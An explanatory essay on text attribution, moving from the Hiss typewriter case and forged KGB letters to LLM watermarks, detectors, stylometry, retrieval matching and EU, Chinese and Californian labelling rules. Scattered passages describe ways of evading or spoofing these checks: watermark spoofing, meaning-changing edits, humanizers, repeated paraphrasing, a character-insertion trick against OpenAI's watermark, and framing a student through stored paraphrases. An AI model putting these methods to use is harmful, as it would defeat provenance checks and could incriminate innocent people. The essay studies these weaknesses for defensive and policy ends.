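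The copy was good but imperfect. A document examiner in Chicago looked at early samples and said they all came from one machine. Tytell had finished only 25 of the 42 pieces of type by then, so either the samples avoided the other letters or the examiner overlooked obvious differences. Evelyn Ehrlich, who had spent more than ten years detecting deceptive prints for a Harvard museum, later used a microscope to tell the two machines apart by a few small details. She already knew there were two, and wrote that she might not have believed it otherwise. Elizabeth McCarthy, the examiner who checked Tytell's progress, could also tell them apart. The experiment makes it quite plausible that a copy could deceive an examiner who did not suspect one, but does not show that a copy could go undetected in a determined search for differences.

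### Was the Hiss typewriter a forgery?

Lane used Tytell's machine to support a motion for a new trial. He argued that Woodstock No. 230,099, which the defence itself had found and put in evidence, was a forgery that Chambers had used to type the Baltimore documents. The chemist Daniel Norman found irregular blobs of solder on 29 of the 42 typebars and thought somebody had deliberately reshaped the type. Ehrlich believed the machine could not have typed some of the Hiss family's letters. The serial number suggested the factory had built it in the summer of 1929, perhaps after Priscilla Hiss's father had already bought the family's typewriter. If the family had never owned this machine, its close resemblance to theirs would be hard to explain as chance.

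The government answered most of this. Employees of the Woodstock factory said that the solder looked normal, that the company mixed type from different batches, and that ordinary wear explained the marks. The production records were incomplete, and the factory had skipped 13,452 serial numbers in 1929. McCarthy, a defence witness, wrote that she would have concluded by the usual tests that one machine had typed all three sets of samples.

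Judge Goddard of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York refused a new trial in *United States v. Hiss* (1952). Chambers would have had about three months to build the typewriter, whereas Tytell had taken more than a year and still not made a perfect copy. There was no evidence that Chambers had the skill or the tools, and he was on bad terms with the Communists who might have helped him. He would also have had to leave the forgery where the defence would find it, and hope that nobody found the real one. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the decision in 1953.

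The time Tytell needed is weaker evidence against forgery than it seems, because he worked in his spare time and lost months searching for type, an engraver and a willing examiner. A well-equipped workshop could have been much faster. *Forgery by Typewriter*, a page on the pro-Hiss site algerhiss.com, cites a 1992 book's claim that by 1940 British intelligence had people in Canada who could copy any typewriter. Even if that is true, nobody has shown that such people worked for Chambers. A forged typewriter also would not explain the four notes that Hiss admitted were in his handwriting.

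The site is a useful source for Tytell's account, but it needs checking against the court's. According to its introduction to *Affidavit of Forgery Expert Evelyn Ehrlich on the Baltimore Documents*, Ehrlich concluded that typewriter No. 230,099 typed neither set of documents. But Goddard quotes her as saying she could not form a definite opinion about the Baltimore documents, which mattered most.

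Owen thought in 1982 that the typewriter's origin was irrelevant, because Hiss had conceded that one machine typed both sets of pages. This is a good answer if the defence had simply found the wrong Woodstock, but a poor one to the forgery theory, since a successful copy would have led Hiss's experts to make the same concession. Goddard's other reasons, however, make the theory improbable. According to The New York Review of Books, its supporters have since discarded it, and a later author proposed instead that Chambers had swapped the family's typewriter for another.

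A police force could have incriminated someone without Tytell's skills. Soviet officers who searched a flat and typed a sample on the suspect's machine could also have typed a leaflet on it, and an honest examiner would then have matched the leaflet to that machine. The value of a typewriter match therefore depends on who had access to the machine, including the investigators.

### The supposed KGB letters

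Type can also expose a forgery. In October 2024 Chris Alexander, a former Canadian MP, told a parliamentary committee that the journalist David Pugliese had been a paid Russian agent since the 1980s. He submitted what he said were KGB records from an archive in Kyiv. The Maple reports that a retired police officer who runs a document-examination business had studied the records under a microscope and pronounced them genuine. An archive official also found their paper and style consistent with the period, but neither of the relevant Ukrainian archives could find the records.

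The researcher Giuseppe Bianchin then showed the letters to the type designer Erik van Blokland, who recognised his own typeface, Trixie. Van Blokland designed it in 1991 according to *Of Forgeries and Fonts* (2025), a newsletter from his company LettError, or in 1993 according to The Maple. The letters he examined were dated 1990, so they would be forgeries in either case.

Trixie is a computer font that imitates typewriting, including specks of dirt. In the letters, the same speck appeared in the same place each time a character occurred. On a real typewriter, the pressure and the dirt vary from one stroke to the next. The specks also matched between a letter supposedly typed in Kyiv and a reply from Moscow, a match that two typewriters could not have produced. A second examiner, Bernhard Haas, agreed that the specks pointed to a computer font.

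Nobody has established who made the letters. The letters contained no claim that the KGB had recruited Pugliese, but Alexander used them to accuse him under parliamentary privilege, so Pugliese could not sue. The forgery was much cruder than Tytell's typewriter, but it still deceived an examiner. A more careful forger might leave fewer clues. Van Blokland notes that the current version of the typeface has less dust and can vary its letters.

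### A genuine watermark on altered text

People can imitate some watermarks without the key. In *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) warn that if a watermark contains an account number, an imitation could incriminate a particular customer.

Gloaguen and colleagues also developed a test for recognising imitations, which contain irregularities that genuine watermarked text lacks. The provider runs it on text that the ordinary detector has already flagged, much as Ehrlich re-examined typing that seemed to match. With a threshold that would wrongly reject 1% of genuine texts, the test caught at least 91% of imitations at 3,000 tokens, but only between 16% and 62% at 500 tokens, depending on the method and settings. Most threatening letters are much shorter than 500 tokens. The researchers also accept that better imitations might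 not leave the same traces.

A forger can also change the meaning of a genuine watermarked text. *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) gives an example in which drastic changes lowered the detector's score only from 0.95 to 0.85.

Earlier arithmetic shows why this works. In the green-list example, a text of 200 tokens had 140 green ones and a z-score of 5.7. Suppose it is a news summary stating that a court cleared a minister of fraud, and someone replaces three tokens so that the court convicted her. Each replacement affects two tests, so the expected number of green tokens falls only to

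194 × 0.7 + 6 × 0.5 ≈ 139

and z to about 5.5. The detector is right that the model chose nearly all the words. But anyone who concluded that the model had accused the minister would be wrong, and so would a court that blamed the customer whose account produced the original.

In a typed document, an examiner might notice that the altered words came from a different typewriter or were slightly out of line. The watermark provides no such clue, because 60 of the original 200 tokens were already red and a few more do not stand out. Providers want a watermark to survive light editing, which includes changing a single word, such as "cleared" to "convicted".

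### Signatures that anyone can check

If a provider publishes the key to an ordinary watermark, anyone can use it to check a text or forge the mark. If the provider keeps the key secret, people have to trust its detector, even when a court is deciding whether the provider's model produced something harmful. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Publicly Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, call this a conflict of interest.

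They replace the statistical pattern with a digital signature, which uses a pair of keys. Only the holder of the private key can sign, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. The software embeds it in the text like this:

1. The model writes a short opening passage of about ten tokens.
2. The software signs that passage with the private key, producing a signature of 768 bits.
3. The model writes the next ten tokens. A public formula turns them into a 0 or a 1, and if this is not the first bit of the signature, the model tries again.
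4. The model repeats the third step for each of the remaining bits.

To check a text, the detector applies the same formula to each group of ten tokens, reassembles the signature and tests it against the opening. An unrelated text has a negligible chance of passing.

The main cost is length. One complete signature takes

10 + 768 × 10 = 7,690 tokens

or roughly 5,800 words, far more than most chatbot answers. The model also has to write each group about twice on average.

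The signature is fragile too. Changing one token in a group has a 50% chance of flipping that group's bit, and one wrong bit makes the signature invalid. If an editor changes ten groups, the signature survives about once in 1,000 times. A single change after the opening goes undetected half the time, so a valid signature does not prove that nobody altered the later text. People would no longer need to trust the provider's detector, but they would have to trust the provider to keep the private key safe and not misuse it.

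### Recovering the original wording

*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) describes a scheme meant to make signatures tolerate editing. The software divides a response into blocks and computes a short fingerprint of each one. It signs the fingerprint, then hides the fingerprint and signature in the next block. A detector can use the fingerprint to tell whether another block differs from the original in only a few places.

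Their definition of unforgeability covers people who have used the model and studied its output. Let V(x) = 1 mean that the detector accepts a text x, and C(x, y) = 1 that x is close to a response y. The detector should, with negligible exceptions, satisfy

V(x) = 1 only if C(x, y) = 1 for some response y that the forger received

This would stop a forger from putting a provider's mark on an entirely new text, but not from altering the news summary, because replacing "cleared" with "convicted" leaves the text close to the original. Lin and colleagues therefore add a way to recover the original wording from the fingerprint, so a reader could see that the model had written "cleared". They also suggest that an instructor could recover the AI-written text that a student had adapted and judge whether the student's use of it was permissible.

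The method has proofs of security but is so far a theoretical construction. Each block must be long and varied enough to hold a fingerprint and a signature, and checking requires at least two blocks. The guarantee against forgery does not cover the final block, because no later block contains its signature. The scheme also tolerates only substitutions, because inserting or deleting a word can shift everything after it out of line with the blocks. The publicly checkable version tolerates fewer changes than the one with a secret detection key. Public checking could also compromise privacy, because a reader with the public key might be able to recover a name that a user replaced before publishing a text.

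### Comparing a claim with the ledger

Song and Shahabi's framework of ideal attribution approaches forgery from the other side, by comparing the detector's verdict with R, the verdict that their imagined ledger would give. A false positive is any text for which

V(x) = 1 and R(x) = 0

This definition covers deliberate forgeries as well as coincidences. Song and Shahabi found that an existing family of watermarks, built on error-correcting codes, can survive edits to text from ordinary language models but does not rule out false positives on text written by people who have used the model and its detector.

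Even a perfect ledger needs a careful rule for what counts as attributable. If someone asked a model to copy a page of *The Hobbit*, that page would be in the ledger. Song and Shahabi would exclude passages that the model was very likely to produce given the prompt. If the rule allowed close matches, the altered news summary would also count, so a court would still have to read the original.

Looking up a text in a ledger does not make the text longer, and the provider can decide how much editing to allow for. But the provider would have to keep every customer's conversations, although some business customers pay for a service that does not retain them. A court would also have to trust that the ledger was complete and that nobody had added to it. Song and Shahabi therefore do not propose that providers keep one.

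### What a match could prove in a disciplinary or criminal case

A careful typewriter comparison can be strong evidence in a criminal trial that one machine typed two sets of pages. It should not be enough to convict anyone, because it does not establish who typed them or rule out a forgery. The jury in the Hiss case also had evidence that did not depend on the typewriter. Hiss had handwritten some of the notes, and his bank records showed a $400 withdrawal four days before Chambers bought a car with money that Chambers said Hiss had lent him.

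A positive result from a current watermark detector is weaker evidence. In a university, where the standard of proof is usually whether misconduct is more likely than not, it would justify asking a student for drafts and an explanation. It should not decide the case alone, since the student may have used the model only for translation or may have quoted someone else's text. If the student has no drafts and cannot explain the argument, the combined evidence might be enough.

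In a criminal court, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, a watermark should serve only as a lead or as support for other evidence. Even if it contains an account number, prosecutors would still need login records and evidence from the suspect's devices. The defence should be able to have an independent expert test the detector. However, an expert who received the secret key could also forge the watermark, so the court would have to control access to the key closely.

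A valid public signature could prove to the criminal standard that someone with the provider's private key signed a particular passage. It would not show who wrote the prompt or what they meant to do with the answer.

Evidence that excludes a source can be much stronger than evidence that identifies one. A typeface designed in 1991 is enough to reject a letter dated 1990, however convincing the stamps and signatures are. A missing watermark cannot rule out a suspected source in the same way, because ordinary editing may have removed it.

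## Attributing text that carries no watermark

A model that applies no watermark is like a typewriter that nobody sampled. An investigator can attribute its text only by its writing style or by copies of its output that the provider kept.

### Open-weight models

The software that draws a model's tokens also applies a watermark such as the green list, and users of an open-weight model run that software themselves. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) point out in *OpenStamp* that these users can easily switch the watermark off. The text then never carries a mark, so nobody has to reword it to remove one.

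This matters more because open-weight models write well. In late 2026 the best of them are only some months behind the leading closed models, and an essay or a leaflet does not need the best model. Someone who prefers an answer from Claude or ChatGPT can also use an open-weight model to reword it.

A developer can try to build the mark into the model's parameters, or weights, so that any software that runs the model produces marked text. OpenStamp does this by changing only the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token:

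scores = (U + ΔW) h

Here h is a list of numbers that represents the text so far, U is the original last layer and ΔW is what the developer adds to it. Adding ΔW raises the scores of the tokens on one of a fixed number of green lists. The meaning of the text so far determines which list applies, so the same list will often apply to a paraphrase. To test a text, the developer measures how much more likely its tokens are under the marked model than under the original model.

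The original weights must stay secret, because anyone with both versions could recover ΔW by subtracting one from the other. The method therefore cannot protect a model whose original weights are already public. It also has no fixed false-positive rate. Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that typical scores for unmarked text vary with its source. This variation would be a serious weakness in a disciplinary case.

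In tests on Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from 2023, the detector found at least 99.9% of watermarked 200-token passages at a false-positive rate of 1%. After a language model paraphrased the passages, the detector found 91% of them for Llama-2-7B and 79% for Mistral-7B.

The bigger problem is that people routinely alter the models they download. Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned the marked Llama model (trained it further on examples) to follow instructions. Afterward, they could still detect the mark in all its news-like text but in only 70% of its answers to instructions. *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports that detection of a different built-in mark fell to 70% after 300 steps of fine-tuning and 37% after 1,500, even with a lenient false-positive rate of 5%. By contrast, *MarkTune* (2025) describes a mark that resists such changes and is nearly as detectable as an ordinary watermark.

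Crude removal failed in one test, where Bakshi and colleagues replaced OpenStamp's marked layer with a blank one and retrained it on 800 million tokens. The model still predicted text far worse than before. But a user who wants unmarked text can use one of the many unmarked models instead of attacking a marked one.

### Do models have a typeface?

Digital text can appear in any font, so the shapes of its letters don't reveal its source, but its wording may. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 responses from each model, trained a classifier on 10,000 from each and tested it on the rest. The classifier identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

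Much of the evidence was in the vocabulary. When Sun and colleagues removed the punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words, a new classifier trained on the result was still right 88.9% of the time. ChatGPT tended to use "certainly" and "overall", and Claude "according to" and "based on". With all the words blanked out, a classifier was still right 73.1% of the time from the pattern of headings, lists and bold type.

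The researchers also had GPT-4o mini rewrite the responses. Accuracy was 91.4% after paraphrasing, 91.8% after translation into Chinese and 58.1% after summarizing in one paragraph. Sun and colleagues trained each classifier on text that the same model had rewritten in the same way. An investigator with a single reworded page would rarely know what had reworded it, and so could not expect accuracy this high.

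The models in that experiment date from 2024. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, several of them newer, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and a version of DeepSeek-V4. Using a simpler classifier and about 800 prompts, they identified the source 81% of the time, where guessing would give 12.5%. Accuracy fell to 72% after a full paraphrase, and to 56% when they also removed the formatting, capitals and punctuation and cut words from both ends of the text.

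Both experiments included the true source among the candidates, as the Forensic Sciences Foundation did in its 1977 test of typewriter examiners. In a further test, Sun and colleagues trained a classifier without Grok's responses, and it attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. An investigator whose samples did not include the real source could therefore repeatedly name the wrong company, and the high accuracy in the main experiment would not reveal the problem.

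### A make, not a machine

Even a correct match identifies only the model. The patterns in its text are class characteristics, shared by everyone who uses GPT-4o or everyone who runs the same open-weight model. Copies of a model do not wear, so they do not acquire individual defects the way a typewriter acquires chipped type and bent typebars.

The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on identical data can still develop recognisable differences, because training involves some randomness. These differences resemble accidents of manufacture, but every copy of the finished model has them, just as typewriters with type from one faulty batch share the same flaws.

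Related models are harder to tell apart. Modarres and colleagues compared pairs of Llama models and were right 61% to 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For Llama 3.1 and 3.3, two versions of the same size, the figure was 66%. A new version can therefore differ enough to make old samples less useful, yet be similar enough that a classifier confuses it with its predecessor. Anyone keeping a collection of samples would have to renew it with every release, as the KGB needed newer sheets for worn typewriters.

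Fine-tuning can change a model's habits much more. Sun and colleagues trained two models, one from the Llama family and one from the Gemma family, on the same dialogues written by ChatGPT. Their accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. They then trained two copies of a third model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. A model can evidently pick up its habits from another model's text, so writing that resembles ChatGPT's may come from a model trained on ChatGPT's answers. Typewriter examiners had a similar difficulty with machines fitted with replacement type.

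A privately fine-tuned model could be more like an individual typewriter, since only a few people might have it. Modarres and colleagues report that even small adaptations of the same model can be told apart. But an investigator would need sample text from the model in question for comparison, and its owner is unlikely to provide any.

Prompts seem to matter less, at least when they concern only length and layout. In a test of four smaller models, telling them to answer in at most 100 words reduced attribution accuracy from 96.3% to 93.0%, and asking for plain text reduced it to 91.4%. An instruction to imitate a particular novelist would be a harder test. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* warns that attribution by writing habits is sensitive to instructions and to the settings that control how a model picks tokens.

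### Trained detectors

Commercial detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero address the simpler question of whether a machine wrote the text at all. The developer trains a classifier on many examples of human and AI writing. The classifier scores each new text, and the user treats anything above a threshold as AI-written. The false-positive rate has to be measured on human writing, whereas a watermark's can be calculated from a key, and the measured rate may not apply to other kinds of writing.

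Texts from before ChatGPT are the safest test of how often detectors flag human writing, because people almost certainly wrote them. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period, while an openly available detector flagged 1,593, or 8%. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram and GPTZero on 306 academic abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and neither flagged any. With a sample of that size, the true rate of false flags could still be about 1%.

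GPTZero and Pangram can produce many more false positives if users treat weaker labels as evidence of AI writing. Both can label a text "mixed" rather than "AI". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that both had very low false-positive rates on university applicants' essays from before ChatGPT when only the "AI" label counted. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" labels and less confident results were also counted. Pangram's was also much higher with "mixed" included.

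Old web pages and abstracts may be an easy test for detectors, since developers could have used similar text as human examples in training. For recent writing, nobody knows for certain which texts humans wrote. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 14.9% of abstracts from 2023 to 2025, while GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Pangram's rate ranged from 2.1% in chemistry to 26.6% in theology, which the researchers see as a sign that detectors treat disciplines unequally.

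Pangram flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015. If theological prose alone triggered it a quarter of the time, it should have flagged about 20 of them. Real AI use is therefore the more likely reason for most of the recent flags, although some authors may have picked up phrases from chatbots without using one to write.

### Who is flagged and who escapes

The writers most at risk may be those who used AI only to polish their own work. Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of each abstract. Pangram flagged 64% of the polished abstracts from the older period and 80% from the newer one, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The instructions allowed substantial rewriting, so these rates do not apply to someone who used AI only to correct grammar. But the ideas came from the original authors, and a university might well permit this kind of help.

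The same experiment showed that a more determined user could easily evade the detectors. Karr and colleagues ran the AI-written and AI-polished abstracts through a commercial "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to avoid detection, and the detectors then flagged fewer than 4% of them. The researchers did not check whether the abstracts kept their meaning, which would matter to a scientist but perhaps less to a spammer.

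Another concern since 2023 has been that detectors mistake the work of people writing in a second language for AI text. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes an experiment in which the detectors available at the time flagged more than half of non-native speakers' English test essays, but almost none of the essays by American eighth-graders. Many detectors treated predictable words as a sign of AI, and writers with a limited vocabulary tend to use them. False positives fell sharply when the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the test essays. Simplifying the American essays increased false positives.

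Some research detectors are still very unreliable on writing by non-native English speakers. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers wrote between 2018 and 2022, and found false-positive rates ranging from 0% to 100%. They also tested versions of the same manuscripts revised by professional editors, so that the style changed but the author and content did not. The effect of editing depended on the detector. It lowered one detector's false-positive rate from 16.7% to 7.6% and raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%.

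One of the three researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. The researchers did not test Pangram or GPTZero, so it is unclear whether the best commercial detectors still treat non-native writers worse. These detectors do miss more AI text in languages other than English. Pangram 4 caught only 71% of the non-English examples in the web study's test collection.

### A limit on every detector

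Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that detection must fail if AI and human writing become sufficiently alike. For any detector D,

AUROC(D) ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human text. It is 1/2 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much AI text and human text differ overall. It is 0 if AI and people are equally likely to produce any given text, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

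A related limit is easier to apply. The share of AI texts that a detector catches cannot exceed its false-positive rate plus TV.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most AI text a detector can catch at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.99 | 90% |

Even a fairly large difference between human and AI writing is therefore not enough for reliable accusations. Sadasivan and colleagues expect the difference to shrink as models improve. They estimated it for four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and found that the larger versions' output was closer to human text. To make the calculation manageable, they sorted all tokens into five groups, which discards most of the information a detector would use.

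More recent results suggest that the distance has not shrunk much for ordinary chatbot prose. Pangram caught about 97% of the abstracts that Gemini 3 Flash wrote from scratch and flagged none of the 306 older human ones. By the limit above, TV for those two kinds of text must be well over 0.9. This may be partly because companies train chatbots to answer in a helpful, tidy style that most people don't write in. A better model doesn't have to sound more human unless someone wants it to. The theorem is a greater threat to detection when someone deliberately trains a model to imitate people.

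A watermark avoids the problem by deliberately making a model's text statistically different from human text. Sadasivan and colleagues note that the total variation distance (TV) between watermarked and human text can be high even if a reader cannot tell them apart.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the limit applies to a single text, and that an investigator can often collect more. If δ is the TV for one sample and ε is the AUROC that the detector should reach, they put the number of independent samples needed at the order of

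n = (1/δ²) × ln(1/(1 − ε))

With δ = 0.1 and a target of 0.95, the number of samples needed is about 300, multiplied by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Halving δ quadruples this number. More samples help unless human and AI writing are exactly alike.

A longer text also helps, as it does with a watermark. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) describes a detector whose average performance improved as the researchers gave it the first 64, 128 and then 256 tokens of the same texts. The survey *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) suggests joining several short posts by the same author.

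Both sides are right about different cases. Three hundred posts may well be enough to show that a bot runs a social media account, provided the owner wrote none of them. But even sound mathematics doesn't help an investigator who has only an anonymous two-sentence threat and no other text to analyze with it.

### Searching the provider's own records

A provider can avoid judging style by storing its model's responses and searching them for a close match. This is the nearest counterpart to a file of typeface samples, because both methods compare an unknown text with known ones to find the closest. If the provider kept every response, the collection would be a working approximation of the ledger that Song and Shahabi imagined. If it also stored the account and time for each response, a match could lead directly to a customer.

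Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, tested two ways to search. The first compares the meaning of texts through embeddings, as the DEW watermark does. It computes

score = max over i of (y · yᵢ) / (|y| |yᵢ|)

where y is the embedding of the unknown text and yᵢ that of the i-th stored response. The score is 1 for an exact copy, and the provider reports a match above a chosen threshold. The second way, BM25, is an older search method that looks for shared words and gives rare ones more weight.

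The researchers wrote answers to questions with GPT-2, then had another model reword them heavily and change the order of the content. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the results were:

| Method | Original answers | Reworded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Green-list watermark | 100% | 55.8% |
| OpenAI's trained detector of 2023 | 59.2% | 32.7% |
| Stored responses, search by meaning | 100% | 87.7% |
| Stored responses, BM25 | 100% | 97.8% |

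That collection held only 3,000 responses. With 15 million, BM25 still found 97.3% of paraphrased passages based on books and 80.4% of those based on Wikipedia. It needed about 50 tokens to work well, and with 20 it found fewer than a quarter.

A larger collection makes accidental matches more likely, so the provider has to raise the threshold and misses more paraphrases. For the Wikipedia passages, detection was 90.0% with one million responses, almost ten points higher. ChatGPT had about 2 billion visits a month in 2023. If each visit produced one response, and detection kept falling by the same amount with every fifteenfold increase in the collection, it would be about 63% for a single month's output. This is a rough extrapolation, and a better search method might offset the decline.

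Storage is a smaller obstacle. Krishna and colleagues estimated that all of ChatGPT's responses in 2023 would fill five terabytes a month, about as much as a portable hard disk holds. Searching a month's responses would take 130 seconds on a laptop. *SEFD* (2024) calls the size of the collection and the computing it requires a significant limitation. Use of ChatGPT has also grown since 2023, but a company that can afford to generate the text can probably afford to store and search it.

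Repeated paraphrasing is more damaging. When Sadasivan and colleagues had a model reword each text several times in succession, detection by this method fell from 100% to below 60%. Human raters thought about 70% of the passages from one of their paraphrasing programs had kept the content well.

The same researchers found a simple way to incriminate an innocent writer. A malicious teacher asks the chatbot to paraphrase a student's essay, and the provider stores the result. The student's original then matches the stored paraphrase. This worked every time in their test. The provider could defend the student by checking the prompt, which would contain the essay, or by comparing dates. But if it reported only "match" or "no match", the student would not know there was anything to check. A student who asked a chatbot to proofread an essay could cause the same false match by accident.

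Matching also requires a company to keep conversations that people may have expected it to delete. A search tool could reveal private information even if it never displayed a stored text. For example, someone who suspected a colleague of drafting a resignation letter with ChatGPT could submit a likely version and see whether it matched. The 2023 survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* also predicts that parties to court cases may ask for access to these records.

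Shorter retention would reduce these risks but limit what the provider could trace. Krishna and colleagues noted that OpenAI at the time kept conversations for at least 30 days, even when users had opted out of longer storage. If it deleted them on day 31, it could not trace a threatening letter that someone generated in March and posted in May. The provider could instead keep only the embeddings, which are harder to read than the responses. But it could not then use BM25, the more accurate method in these tests, because BM25 needs the words.

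## Who must mark text, who holds the key and who may trace

The Soviet state ordered the typeface samples, kept them on file, ran the laboratory and prosecuted the people it caught. In the European Union, several bodies share the corresponding powers over AI text.

| Power | Soviet typewriters | AI text in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring a sample or mark | Local committees, almost certainly for the KGB | EU lawmakers |
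| Keeping the file or key | KGB | Provider |
| Testing an anonymous text | KGB laboratory | Provider's detector |
| Finding the user | KGB | Provider, from its account records |
| Checking the test | Nobody outside the state | Regulators, and a court if the case reaches one |
| Punishing the user | State prosecutors and courts, or a KGB warning | Courts, universities, employers |

The provider has more of these powers than anyone else. It chooses the key, runs the detector and knows which account sent the prompt. Unlike the KGB, it cannot arrest anyone, and it loses business if customers think it informs on them. But a government could get much of what the KGB had by ordering a provider to use its powers for the state.

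### What the law requires

The main rules are Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, and California's AI Transparency Act. None of them requires a mark that names the user.

| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Covered, with exceptions | Visible label required, hidden watermark only encouraged | Not covered |
| Provider's name in the mark | Encouraged | Required in file metadata | Required in images, video and audio |
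| User's name in the mark | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Set by other laws | $5,000 per violation per day |

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format and make them detectable. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm William Fry, the Commission proposed a six-month delay for systems already on the market, and Parliament wanted three months. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) set the delay at four months, so the duty has covered those systems since 2 December. Providers do not have to go back and mark older text.

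In July the European Commission (2026) published guidelines on how it interprets Article 50. Source code, including its comments, and very short outputs such as captions are exempt. Systems that the law authorises for investigating crime are also exempt, so an undercover police chatbot can write unmarked text. Grammar correction and translation count as standard editing and need no mark, but summaries and substantial paraphrases do. Anthropic's watermark also covers translations, so a student who translates an essay with Claude could get into trouble because of a mark that EU law did not require.

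The guidelines are fairly clear that the marking duty concerns how a text was produced, not who created it, and that providers should not process information about the creator for marking or detection. This does not amount to a ban on account numbers, because a provider could argue that it wanted the number for another purpose, such as preventing fraud. The dispute would then depend on general data protection law. The guidelines are also only an interpretation, and the EU's Court of Justice could reject it.

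The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out the practical details. Signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens. Other formats, such as images and PDF files, normally need signed metadata as well, but plain text has no place to store it. The European Commission lists 95 signatories to the section for providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI are not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 50 and show the authorities by other means that they do.

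National market surveillance authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the duty, and anyone can complain to them. The maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts for a large company and the lower for a small one. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore owe €300 million.

Article 50 also has a rule for publishers that may affect anonymity more directly than watermarks do. An organisation that publishes AI-written text to inform people about matters of public interest must label it, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Under the Commission's guidelines, a publisher relying on this exception should publish the identity and contact details of the responsible person, company or office. The editors of the *Chronicle of Current Events* could hardly have done that. A modern equivalent could avoid this disclosure by labelling its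 articles as AI-written, and the Act does not cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

### China and California

Four Chinese government agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration, issued the labelling measures in March 2025, effective 1 September. Text from a chatbot or writing tool needs a visible notice, for example at the beginning or end, or in the interface around it. Providers must also put a hidden label in a file's metadata, with the provider's name or code and a number for the item. China's rules on text are technically weaker than the EU's, because copying a paragraph out of the file leaves the metadata behind and the visible notice is easy to delete, though the measures forbid deleting it maliciously.

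The measures do, however, make it much easier to trace a user. The item number does not identify anyone, but a provider can record which account it belongs to, and separate Chinese rules from 2022 require providers of such services to verify their users' real identities. A provider may supply text without the visible label if a user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the provider must then keep a log of who received it for at least six months. The measures leave penalties to other laws.

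California's act covers images, video and audio, but not text, from systems with more than a million monthly users. Lawmakers moved its start from January 2026 to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's. The hidden disclosure must give the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The provider must offer the public a free detector that does not reveal personal information found in the content. A year-long violation would cost $1.825 million, a small sum for the companies concerned.

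### Why OpenAI held its watermark back

In August 2024 OpenAI disclosed, in an update to its post *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online*, that it had developed a text watermark but not released it. OpenAI described the watermark as highly accurate, even after local changes such as paraphrasing. But people could easily defeat it by translating the text, rewording it with another model, or having ChatGPT put a special character between all the words and then deleting the characters. After the deletion, the detector would test each word against the wrong preceding tokens.

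OpenAI also said it worried that a watermark could stigmatise non-native speakers who use AI to write in English. It was looking into signed metadata for text as an alternative.

The Wall Street Journal reported the same month that the tool had been ready for about a year and was 99.9% effective on long enough texts. In a company survey, nearly a third of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it marked their text and a rival did not. OpenAI's published reasons were sound, but the survey probably mattered too. If only one provider marks its text, it risks losing customers, while much of the benefit goes to teachers, publishers and other third parties. If its main competitors all have to mark theirs too, customers have less reason to leave.

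OpenAI's actions since then fit this explanation. Its current watermark, textGrain, still does badly once people edit the text, so the objection from 2024 still stands, but the law has changed. OpenAI also switched the mark on for ChatGPT only in the EU, whereas Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide. OpenAI may have had other reasons for that choice, but if it had come to see text watermarks as a benefit to its users, it would have had little reason to limit them to the EU.

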